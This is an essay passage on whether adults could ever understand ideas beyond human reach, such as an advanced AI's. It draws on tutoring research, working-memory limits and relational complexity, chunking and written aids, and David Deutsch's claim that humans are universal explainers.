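After years of lessons, the chimpanzees Ai and Sheba still had to learn each numeral separately. A child who can't follow algebra at eight can usually learn at least some of it by fourteen. In those six years the child's brain matures, but the child also gets more schooling. Bruner (1974), in *The Course of Cognitive Growth*, argues that growth happens "from the outside in as well as from the inside out". In his view, minds develop largely by mastering techniques that a culture passes on, and language is the prime example.

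Arguments that human understanding is limited compare us to children as well as to animals. McGinn compares us to five-year-olds, who could grow up to be physicists, and Nagel to nine-year-olds who never grow up. An adult trying to follow an AI resembles an ordinary child in having language, written notation and perhaps a teacher who already understands the subject. But the adult's brain has finished growing, and the adult, unlike the child, will never develop the same kind of mind as the teacher.

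Which comparison fits better therefore depends on how much of a child's progress comes from teaching and how much from growth. If most of it comes from teaching, adults might keep extending what they can understand, as the deaf Nicaraguan adults did when they learned to keep track of exact numbers. If most of it comes from growth, an adult who reaches the limit of what a mature brain can grasp may be as stuck as the chimpanzee Ai was.

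The North Carolina trial suggests that teaching matters, since the pupils got worse at general arguments after the lessons stopped, even though they were a year older. But those arguments are within reach of most adults, so the result may not carry over to ideas that no adult has yet understood. Tao's childhood suggests that differences between brains matter too, because no curriculum has brought ordinary seven-year-olds near his level. In most of the experiments, though, children were taught in groups or whole classes, and one-to-one tutoring might take them further.

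## What tutoring changes and what it leaves unchanged

A tutor with one pupil can go back over whatever that pupil missed, which a teacher with thirty pupils rarely has time to do. If tutored children learn far more than their classmates, some of what looks like a limit in children comes from how schools teach them. But tutoring might only help children reach a point sooner than they would have anyway, or it might stop helping beyond a certain level.

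### Time spent and time needed

In 1963 the American psychologist John Carroll proposed that learning at school is mainly a matter of time. Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, gives Carroll's formula, where f means "a function of":

School learning = f(time spent / time needed)

How much time a pupil spends learning depends on how much time the school allows and how long the pupil perseveres. According to Educational Psychology Interactive's *A Review of Models of the Teaching/Learning Process*, how much time the pupil needs depends on their aptitude, the quality of the teaching and how well they can understand it, given what they already know. Carroll thought of aptitude as an amount of time, so a pupil with a high aptitude for algebra needs little time to learn it from good teaching.

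Suppose one pupil needs 10 hours to learn fractions and another needs 30. On Carroll's account, the second pupil just needs 20 more hours than the first, but a test after 10 hours in the same class will make it look as if that pupil lacks the ability. Carroll thought that nearly all pupils could reach a set standard if they had enough time and used it.

The formula also allows for a limit in principle on what a pupil can learn. If no amount of study would be enough for a pupil, the time needed is infinite and the ratio stays at zero however many hours they put in. Someone has to teach pupils well and for long enough to find out which of them need more hours and which, if any, could never succeed.

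### Bloom's two standard deviations

Researchers usually report the benefit of teaching as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation, written with the Greek letter sigma, measures how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1 puts the average pupil in the higher-scoring group ahead of 84% of the other group, and an effect size of 2 puts them ahead of 98%. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported an effect size of 2 for tutoring.

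The figure came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to one of three kinds of teaching, for 11 lessons over three weeks. Some pupils sat in an ordinary class of about 30. Others had the same class lessons, but after each test they got help with their mistakes and then took another test, a method called mastery learning. The rest had a tutor, alone or with one or two other pupils. Mastery learning raised scores by about one standard deviation and tutoring by about two. About 90% of the tutored pupils reached a level that only the top 20% reached in ordinary classes. Bloom concluded that most pupils have the potential to learn this well.

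Tutoring also seemed to make aptitude matter less. In ordinary classes, pupils' earlier test scores correlated with their final scores at about 0.60, but among tutored pupils the correlation was about 0.25. Bloom acknowledged a simpler explanation, that the tutored pupils' scores were bunched close together. When almost everyone does well on a test of three weeks' work, you can't tell from the scores who would have struggled with something harder.

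Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs, read Anania's and Burke's dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). He found that the effect was real but did not come from tutoring alone. Tutored pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz in Anania's study, or below 90% in Burke's, got feedback and then took a second quiz. In the last week of Anania's study, their scores rose by 30 percentage points from the first quiz to the second. The feedback and retesting gave Burke's tutored pupils about an extra hour of teaching a week. The mastery-learning pupils, who had feedback and retests but no tutors, gained about 1.1 standard deviations. That leaves about 0.9 of the two-standard-deviation effect for everything else, including the tutors' special training.

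The tests were narrow, too. Anania and Burke taught probability to the younger pupils and map-making to the eighth graders because these subjects were new to them. It is easier to produce a large effect when pupils know nothing about the subject at the start. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, in which tutoring had an average effect size of 0.84 on tests that researchers wrote for their own studies and 0.27 on broader standardised tests.

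### Smaller effects in larger programmes

Later reviews have found much smaller effects than Bloom's. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) combined 89 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.29 overall and 0.27 in mathematics. An earlier version, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, had put the average at 0.37. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found an average of 0.42 across 265 trials, but much smaller effects in large American programmes that used standardised tests.

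| Evidence | Effect size | Share of untutored pupils that the average tutored pupil would beat |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, two dissertations | 2.00 | 98% |
| Kraft and colleagues, all trials | 0.42 | 66% |
| Nickow and colleagues, all trials | 0.29 | 61% |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes with 400 to 999 pupils | 0.21 | 58% |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes with 1,000 pupils or more | 0.16 | 56% |

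Some of the decline may come from how researchers calculate effect sizes. Small programmes often choose pupils who are all struggling, so their scores are close together. A 5-point rise in the average score gives an effect size of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 points, but 0.25 when it is 20. Kraft and colleagues also found that larger programmes tend to give each pupil less tutoring, in bigger groups. Kraft told Education Week (2025) that tutoring quality may fall as programmes grow.

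The amount of tutoring varies widely. Von Hippel describes programmes in four American school districts that gave pupils about half an hour a week with a tutor. Only Chicago's had any benefit, with an effect size of 0.06. Some Chicago high schools later gave pupils 45 minutes of tutoring a day, with two pupils to a tutor, and mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations.

On Carroll's account, half an hour of tutoring a week should make little difference to a pupil who needs hundreds of hours, so small effects are poor evidence that pupils have reached a limit. Bloom's large effect is also poor evidence that pupils have no limit, because three weeks of probability lessons for ten-year-olds probably didn't include any idea that anyone would expect to be beyond human understanding.

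### Different starting points, similar rates

One pupil may need more time than another because they learn more slowly or because they start further behind. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues sought to separate these explanations by analysing 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners using educational software, in courses from late elementary school to college. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and languages. The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting in 30 − 2 × 8, and tracked how often students got each skill right on the first attempt, the second, and so on.

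The researchers measured progress in log odds. A student who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. After lectures or reading, the typical student was right about 65% of the time, which gives odds of about 1.86 to 1 and log odds of about 0.62. Each attempt added about 0.1. At that rate, going from 0.62 to 1.39 takes seven or eight attempts, which is close to the median of 7.24 they found for reaching 80%.

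They then compared students at the 25th percentile with students at the 75th, first for starting level and then for learning rate.

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, if students differ only in where they start | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Gain from the first attempt, in percentage points | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, if students differ only in how fast they learn | 7.9 | 6.9 |

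Students who started low needed more than three times as many attempts as those who started high, but slow learners needed only about one more attempt than fast ones. Koedinger and colleagues conclude that anyone with good learning conditions who puts in the practice "will master advanced level calculus". *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) goes further and says the result suggests that with enough opportunities and support "every learner can learn anything".

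Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, repeated the analysis with more than 15,000 school geometry students. All three worked for the company that makes the software the students used. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) examined 612,000 interactions with an online college chemistry course. Students who were weaker in mathematics started lower on topics that used a lot of it, but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

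### Why similar rates may hide large differences

The mathematics educator Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the learning rates are less alike than "astonishing regularity" implies. By Koedinger and colleagues' own figures, the faster student's first gain of 2.6 points is about one and a half times the slower student's 1.7. Skycak's more serious objection is that the software starts measuring only after the lecture or reading, so a student who learns a great deal from the lecture counts as someone who started with more knowledge. Some of the large difference in starting points could therefore come from differences in learning rate before the first attempt.

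The small spread in learning rates also depends on which answers the researchers include. Lee, Klotz and colleagues reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026). Some students had attempted a skill only a few times and others hundreds of times. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to 300 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. Many programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners have shorter records than students who struggle.

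When Lee and colleagues counted only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They also analysed short and long records separately. In one set of high-school geometry data, they estimated from the short records that a student one standard deviation above the average rate learned about three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. From the long records, they estimated a ratio of only about 1.4. They do not claim that either estimate is correct, and say that how much students differ in learning rate remains an open question.

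Even if everyone did learn at the same rate, this method could not detect a limit. Koedinger and colleagues' model represents progress as a straight line in log odds, and any line that slopes upward will eventually pass 80%, 99% or any other level short of 100%. The prediction that a persistent student will master calculus therefore comes partly from the choice of a straight line. But real students sometimes keep practising a skill without getting better at it. Lee and colleagues cite research by Joseph Beck and Yue Gong on this "wheel-spinning". These students may have reached a limit, but they may also need a different explanation or lack an earlier skill, like the children who could not learn about "one more" until they could count out sets.

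The students in these datasets had met the age or entry requirements for the ordinary school and college courses they were taking, so their results are weak evidence that every learner can learn anything. A much harder test would be to have good tutors teach algebra to people with intellectual disabilities for years. If they kept improving, however slowly, that would support Carroll's view that aptitude is the amount of time a learner needs. If they stopped improving at the same point under many different methods, that would suggest that some individuals have limits that more time can't remove. It still wouldn't show that human minds in general have such a limit, because other people do understand algebra.

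### AI tutors and tests without AI

If learners mainly lack hours of patient teaching, AI could supply them cheaply. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. AI tutoring produced gains equivalent to those from expert human tutoring. One AI tutor did this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

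In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) describe a smaller trial of whether pupils could apply what they had learned to something new. They tested Google's own tutoring model with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When the pupils moved on to the next mathematics topic, those the model had helped solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The difference is encouraging, but the study was small and the researchers call it exploratory.

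Other students did better while they had AI and worse once they lost it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI.

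KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test that they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more than students without AI, but did no better or worse than them on the test. The AI models of 2023 are far out of date, but newer ones give correct answers more reliably, so students have even less reason to work problems out themselves.

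Restricting access does not always help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 334 university students in Berlin studied two excerpts from an economics textbook. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI than students who had only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. This tutor worked from the textbook excerpts. The Berlin students were also reading to understand a text, while the Turkish students had a set of problems to get through.

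In the Turkish study, the students with ChatGPT learned less, but their practice scores didn't show it. Mathematicians who relied on a more capable AI for answers could likewise produce more results while understanding fewer of them.

### When slower means never

Nearly all of this research concerns school subjects or introductory college courses. The human tutors had usually understood the material for years, and the pupils needed to learn only a little at a time. Research mathematics, by contrast, requires long chains of ideas, each depending on earlier ones, so a modest difference in learning speed can add up to many years.

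Suppose a theorem rests on 200 linked ideas, each of which takes a good student 60 hours to learn. That makes 12,000 hours, or six years at 2,000 working hours a year. A student who learns ten times more slowly would need 600 hours for each idea, or 60 years for all of them. In a 45-year career, this student would learn 150 of the ideas and never reach the theorem. The student could understand every idea in the chain, so the limit is practical, but to an observer it would look the same as a limit in principle.

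A tutor who cut the slower student's learning time from 60 years to 30 would make it feasible for them to learn the theorem. So better teaching can remove a practical limit without making anyone capable of a new kind of thought.

How long the slower student would take depends heavily on how much people's learning rates differ. If the slower student needed 7.9 attempts for every 6.9 by the faster one, as in Koedinger and colleagues' comparison, work that took the faster student six years would take the slower one a little under seven. With the threefold difference in the short geometry records, it would take 18. Neither difference was measured in people learning research mathematics, where the differences could be larger or smaller.

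Forgetting makes matters worse. *Student Bite Size vs Curriculum Portion Size* argues that students who forget quickly have to spend more of their time on review as they advance, until needing a lot of practice amounts to being unable to learn. If the slower student had to spend 20 hours a year refreshing each idea already learned, reviewing 100 ideas would take all 2,000 hours. Progress would then stop halfway to the theorem, however long the student lived.

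The need for review would not be a limit in principle if good notes or a computer could reduce it. A student who writes down a definition can look it up in a minute instead of relearning it. But to see why a proof works, the student also has to combine several of its ideas at once, and more years of study may not increase how many a person can combine.

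## How much an adult can hold in mind at once

Suppose that five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. Most adults struggle to work out what day tomorrow is, although they only need to know the days of the week. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, use this puzzle to show that a problem can be hard because of how its parts are connected. No phrase in it identifies a day on its own, so the solver has to relate several phrases before they can work through the puzzle step by step.

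Psychologists have tried to measure how many connected parts of an idea an adult can hold in mind at once. If the number is small and fixed, an idea that connects more parts than that might be impossible for anyone to understand.

### Relational complexity

Halford and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its relational complexity, the number of variables that a person must consider together in the hardest step. The number of steps doesn't matter, so counting the peas in a box, which takes many easy steps, has low relational complexity. In the restaurant examples below, the choice of restaurant is one of the variables.

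| Variables | Choosing a restaurant | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The choice depends on how much money you have | 5 is greater than 3 |
| 3 | It also depends on how important the occasion is, and importance matters more when you have plenty of money | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 4 | Hunger makes you spend more too, unless you are really poor | 3/6 = 4/8 |

To check that 3/6 equals 4/8, a person needs all four numbers, since changing any one of them makes the statement false. Halford and colleagues think this is why children find proportions so difficult.

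The order of words can also force people to consider too many variables at once. To understand "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", the reader must fill five roles by working out who saw whom, who met whom and who slept. Glenda Andrews and Halford asked people which sentences in a set they found incomprehensible. Sentences with five roles accounted for 88% of these judgements, and nearly all of those had clauses nested inside each other. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" has the same five roles but is easy to understand, because the reader can deal with one clause at a time.

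### Adults interpreting interactions

The most direct test of the limit used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh carrot cake 5 points higher than frozen carrot cake, but fresh chocolate cake only 2 points higher than frozen. The preference for fresh cake depends on the flavour, which is a two-way interaction of size 5 − 2 = 3. If the two-way interaction is 3 for iced cakes but 1 for plain ones, then freshness, flavour and icing have a three-way interaction.

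Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave problems like this to 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with such data. Each problem had bar graphs of made-up results and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete to match the graphs. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, explains that the researchers chose unfamiliar problems to stop people from grouping the variables in ways they already knew.

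The research paper *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, people did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems got more complex. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

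The exact limit depends on what counts as a variable. In 1998 Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as well as its causes, so a three-way interaction has four variables. By that count, the four-way problems had five variables, and people found them very hard but did not simply guess. The 1998 paper also calls the limit "soft", meaning that performance gets worse gradually as variables are added. In a survey it describes, 30 academics and graduate students named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way.

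Halford told the university that if the world had five dimensions, people couldn't understand it. The experiment does not support this, because people can understand shapes they can't picture. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) points out that mathematicians can work out the number of edges and corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube.

One way to count the edges of a five-dimensional cube is to start with a square, make a copy of it and join each corner to its copy. The result is a cube, which has twice as many edges as the square plus one for each of the square's corners, or 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. Doing the same to the cube gives a tesseract with 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges, and doing it again gives the five-dimensional cube, with 2 × 32 + 16 = 80. Someone who follows this can explain why the answer is 80 and go on to six dimensions.

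### Estimates for adults, children and chimpanzees

Many estimates of working memory capacity are close to four chunks. A chunk is a group of items so familiar that it behaves like one item. The letters F-B-I-C-B-S-I-B-M-I-R-S are twelve items to someone who doesn't recognise them, but only four to someone who sees the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments designed to stop people from forming larger chunks, and found that people could hold about four on average, and usually between three and five.

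Researchers still disagree about this number. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that the limit is on time rather than the number of items, and that every task has its own limit. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, were still running experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. Cowan's and Halford's estimates of four are not fully independent, because in 1998 Halford and colleagues reached theirs partly by assuming that each variable takes up one chunk.

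Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people tested on word lists made more mistakes as the lists got longer. They usually confused one word on the list with another and rarely chose a word that was not on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where, which suggests that the limit is on linking items together, not on storing them.

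Young children can link fewer things at once than adults can. According to Halford and colleagues, children understand relations between two things, such as "larger", by about the age of two. Children under five can build a tower by putting a green block on a blue one and then a red block on the green one. But they can rarely say beforehand whether red or blue will be higher, which requires combining two facts.

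In *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*, Manrique, Read and Walker (2024) keep to their earlier estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind at once, give or take one. With two items, an animal can notice that a stranger looks like a dangerous predator. It would need a third to take into account that this predator can't reach it.

If apes can hold two items in mind and human adults four, a mind that could hold eight might have thoughts that no human could. But the evidence for the ape figure is much less direct than the evidence for the adult one. Manrique and colleagues say that few studies have measured both species in comparable ways, so they estimated most of their figures from experiments on other abilities. In the earlier *Working Memory*, Read (2008) inferred a limit of two or three from evidence such as how chimpanzees crack nuts and how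 fast their minds develop.

A task that seems to test memory directly can still be hard to interpret. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes a search task with boxes on one or two platforms. With four boxes on one platform, the chimpanzees' average efficiency was 0.59, where 1 is perfect and random searching would give 0.58. With two platforms, they did significantly worse than chance. An animal that remembered nothing and searched at random would score at chance, so something other than poor memory, such as a habit of returning to certain places, must have lowered their scores.

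Manrique and colleagues also argue that humans can raise their capacity from about four items to about seven by rehearsing and rearranging the items, and that chimpanzees seem unable to do this. If this is right, the two species differ both in how much they can hold in mind and in what they can do to get around that limit.

### Chunks, steps and paper

Halford and colleagues explain how physics students learn about force without having to think about all the quantities behind it at once. Speed is distance divided by time, which relates three variables. Once speed is familiar, a student can treat it as a single quantity, like the position of a needle on a dial. Acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time it takes, which relates four variables: two speeds, a time and the acceleration. Once the student can treat acceleration as a single quantity too, they can learn that force is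 mass times acceleration, which relates only three variables. Written out in full, the same relation would include two distances, three times, a mass and a force.

A drawback of chunking is that a person who is thinking of speed as one quantity can't also see how it depends on distance and time. To work out what happens when a car covers the same distance in half the time, they have to go back to thinking of speed, distance and time as three variables. Chunks also take time to form. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum physics can do little more than trust the mathematics, while experts can often tell that a result is wrong before doing the calculation.

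People can also split a problem into steps. Few people can multiply 347 by 268 in their heads, but on paper it takes three smaller multiplications and an addition:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 347 × 8 | 2,776 |
| 347 × 60 | 20,820 |
| 347 × 200 | 69,400 |
| Total | 92,996 |

Someone who multiplies 347 by 268 mentally, starting with the hundreds, has a running total of 90,220 after two multiplications. They then have to remember that total, 347 and the digits they have found so far while working out 347 × 8. A pupil using paper can write all of these down. To find 347 × 8, the pupil works out that 8 × 7 is 56, writes down the 6 and carries the 5. The next step, 8 × 4 + 5 = 37, involves only two digits, the number carried and the result. So the hardest steps relate just four numbers, however long the original numbers are.

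A pupil can learn these steps without knowing why they work, but the reason is short. Since 268 is 200 + 60 + 8, 268 rows of 347 dots are the same as 200 rows, 60 rows and 8 rows put together. A pupil who sees this can explain the method, use it on longer numbers and work it out again if they forget it. They understand the multiplication without thinking about all the digits at once.

Notation can shorten a problem as well as store it. If t stands for today, the puzzle about Friday becomes t − 2 + 5 = Friday, or t + 3 = Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

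Even a five-way interaction becomes manageable on paper. With two options for each of the five variables, the full graph has 32 bars. Subtracting each bar for frozen cakes from the matching bar for fresh ones leaves 16 differences. Repeating this for the other four variables leaves 8 numbers, then 4, then 2, then 1, which is the size of the interaction. The whole calculation takes 31 subtractions. The academics tested in 2005 could probably all have done this, so the experiment measured what people can do without such a method.

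### Whether outside aids have an end

Boudry and colleagues argue that people can keep combining aids such as writing, mathematics, computers and other people, and can use each new one to build others. Vlerick had already objected that people who argue for cognitive closure confuse what a mind can do alone with what it can do with help. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because evolution had not prepared them for it. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

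They conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no combination of aids, including those not yet invented, could bring people closer to solving it. They think science is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop suddenly.

This is a strong reply to McGinn, who wrote that human intelligence will never solve the problem of how the mind relates to the body. He would need to know a great deal about future aids to be sure of that. But nobody could meet this standard of proof even if some ideas were beyond us, so McGinn's failure to meet it is not evidence that we can grasp every idea. Boudry and colleagues accept that they can't rule out limits altogether.

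An endless supply of combinations doesn't guarantee that one will work, just as there are endlessly many even numbers and none is 7. The history of science can't settle whether some ideas are beyond human reach, because it records the ideas people did reach and would look equally impressive if there were others they could never reach.

### Ideas that might not come apart

All of these methods split a large problem into smaller ones, but some relations can't be split without losing information. Halford and colleagues give an example of one that can: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. A person could remember these three facts as two shorter lists, one of who played what and one of where each game took place. Combining the lists gives exactly the original facts.

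If Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists would show that John played soccer and that people played soccer at the school, which wrongly suggests that John played soccer there. Splitting the facts in other ways also produces errors, so the person, the game and the place have to stay together. A relation between five or fifty variables could likewise be impossible to split.

But a relation like that can still be easy to understand. Imagine a row of five switches and a lamp that lights up only when an odd number of them are on. You learn nothing about the lamp from the positions of any four switches, so this is a five-way interaction of the kind the academics could not work out. Yet a ten-year-old can understand it by going along the row and keeping track of whether the number switched on so far is odd or even, and the same method works for a thousand switches.

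The running "odd" or "even" is an extra symbol that splits the problem into easy steps. Halford and colleagues doubt that new symbols solve the general problem, because a person may have to grasp the whole relation before they can find the right ones. That may be true of whoever finds the symbols, but other people can learn them afterwards. An AI that could handle fifty variables together might divide a problem in a way no human would have found, and then teach that method to people.

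Some relations have no such shortcut. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches, and its designer chose at random whether it would light up for each combination. There are about a million trillion trillion combinations, so nobody could learn them all. But the lamp would also follow no rule that anyone could understand, and a machine could only look up the answer. An idea beyond human understanding would have to follow a rule that a machine could use to solve new cases, but that nobody could divide into parts small enough for a person to combine.

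Sharing the work may not solve this problem. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though scientists collectively do. Suppose five specialists each understand one part of a proof. A sixth person who understands how the parts fit together can treat each part as a chunk and explain the proof in outline. If nobody understands how they fit, the group may have a correct proof without anyone knowing why the theorem is true. Adding specialists or storing the whole proof on a computer wouldn't help, because someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

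Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues cite, considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals can understand things. A group can understand something in the sense that its members can together explain it, use it and rebuild it. But if each member can only check their own part and pass on the result, they can't explain it even together. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that there may be future theories no one can grasp.

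A first step towards finding such an idea would be to repeat the 2005 experiment with months of training, familiar topics and worksheets. If people learned to explain five-way and six-way interactions and to recognise them in new data, the original limit would be a practical one. If they could do the subtractions but never explain what the results meant, that would suggest a limit on understanding that working on paper does not remove.

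Stronger evidence would be a mathematical result that a machine could demonstrably apply to new problems but that mathematicians could not understand after years of work, even with machines trying to divide it up and teach it to them. The mathematicians would also have to understand equally long results that connect fewer ideas at a time, since otherwise length alone could explain the failure. Even then, someone might find a better way to divide the result. Ruling that out would require a proof that every explanation of the result involves combining more ideas at once than a person can, and such a proof would need a precise definition of an explanation.

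## The argument that humans can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks humans can understand any explanation. He argued for this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that humans may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that this "cannot be so". *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

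Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than we do, but we could eventually understand any idea it had.

### Anything a computer can compute

Deutsch starts from the fact that even the most complicated computation is a long series of very simple operations. Computers add numbers in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, and adding two digits takes only two rules. The computer writes 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1 and 0 otherwise, and it carries 1 if both digits are 1. So 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 carried, or 10, which is two in binary.

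In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal computer, a machine that could carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. In the interview *Deutsch Files II* with Naval, Deutsch says that Turing may only have rediscovered this universality, because Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace more or less understood it a century earlier.

A person with pencil and paper can follow the same simple rules, so a person can also carry out any computation, given enough time and paper. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses this to reject the idea that an AI could be to humans as humans are to insects. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

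1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can.
3. Human brains are universal computers, limited only by their speed and memory.
4. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as an AI has.
5. So people can think anything that an AI can think.

Someone might object that an AI could have a special component for mathematical insight that human brains lack. Deutsch answered a similar objection in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that any such component would itself be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the system, so an artificial device that sent the same signals could do the same job for a person.

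### Why computing is not the same as explaining

Deutsch also told Patel that it is probably possible to give an ape a human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, an ape's brain is already nearly good enough hardware for calculus. Yet no ape has learned calculus, so a mind needs the right program as well as the right hardware to understand everything. Deutsch accepts this, and says that half of his argument is about hardware and half is about software.

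*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates the gap between computing and understanding with the example of a kindergarten child. The child could learn the rules of Boolean logic, which are much like the two rules for adding binary digits, and could then in principle carry out any computation. But the child would have no idea what the rules were for, could not work out a forgotten rule again, and might not even notice that it was missing. The child can therefore compute but does not understand, if understanding means being able to explain, use and rebuild a result.

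An adult who ran an AI's program by hand would be in the same position. If the AI took a trillion steps to find a proof, an adult doing one step a second would need about 32,000 years. Even someone who lived that long might see only digits changing one after another, and finish without understanding why the theorem was true.

Deutsch therefore also needs the premise that human minds run a program that can create and understand any explanation. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he defines a good explanation as one that accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone spent part of each year in the underworld, but many other stories about gods would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis is a better explanation because it would no longer account for the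 seasons if its details were changed. It also correctly predicts that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

One of Deutsch's reasons for the premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. But two minds could both work this way and still differ in which guesses they can form.

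He also argues that if some things made sense only to superhuman minds, believing in them would be like believing in the supernatural, and we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone as our explanation of the seasons. This is a fair objection to answering a particular mystery by saying that only a higher mind could understand it, because that answer would fit any mystery. But it does not show that people can understand every explanation. A theorem could have an ordinary proof, with nothing supernatural about it, that a machine understood and people did not.

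Deutsch is more cautious in the book about whether an AI would be another universal explainer. He calls this a "guess". He allows that there could be other levels of universality, but knows of no plausible argument for them.

### Adults who cannot total a deposit slip

Patel asked Deutsch whether all humans can explain everything that the smartest humans can. Between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. According to Patel, people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel suggested that the theory of universal explainers fails if these people could never explain quantum computing.

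Deutsch replied that some people have such severe brain damage that they can't do even what an ape can. But he thinks almost a quarter of the population is far too many for faulty hardware to be the cause. He attributes their difficulties to software, which includes what people know, what they want and the culture they live in. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, would like to speak Mandarin but will never be motivated enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Someone from a culture where people think in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much more than a language before studying quantum computing, but Deutsch believes they could.

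Patel objected that if low scores were a matter of choice, it would be strange for the same people also to choose lower-paid work. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance.

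Even if genes explain most differences in IQ, those differences may only mean that some people need longer to learn the same things, which Deutsch could accept. But if someone fails to learn quantum computing, he can say that they did not want to enough, lacked the right culture or had brain damage. Because his account can explain any failure so easily, it does badly by his own standard, which is that good explanations are hard to vary. A fairer test would be to give years of good teaching to adults who badly want to learn.

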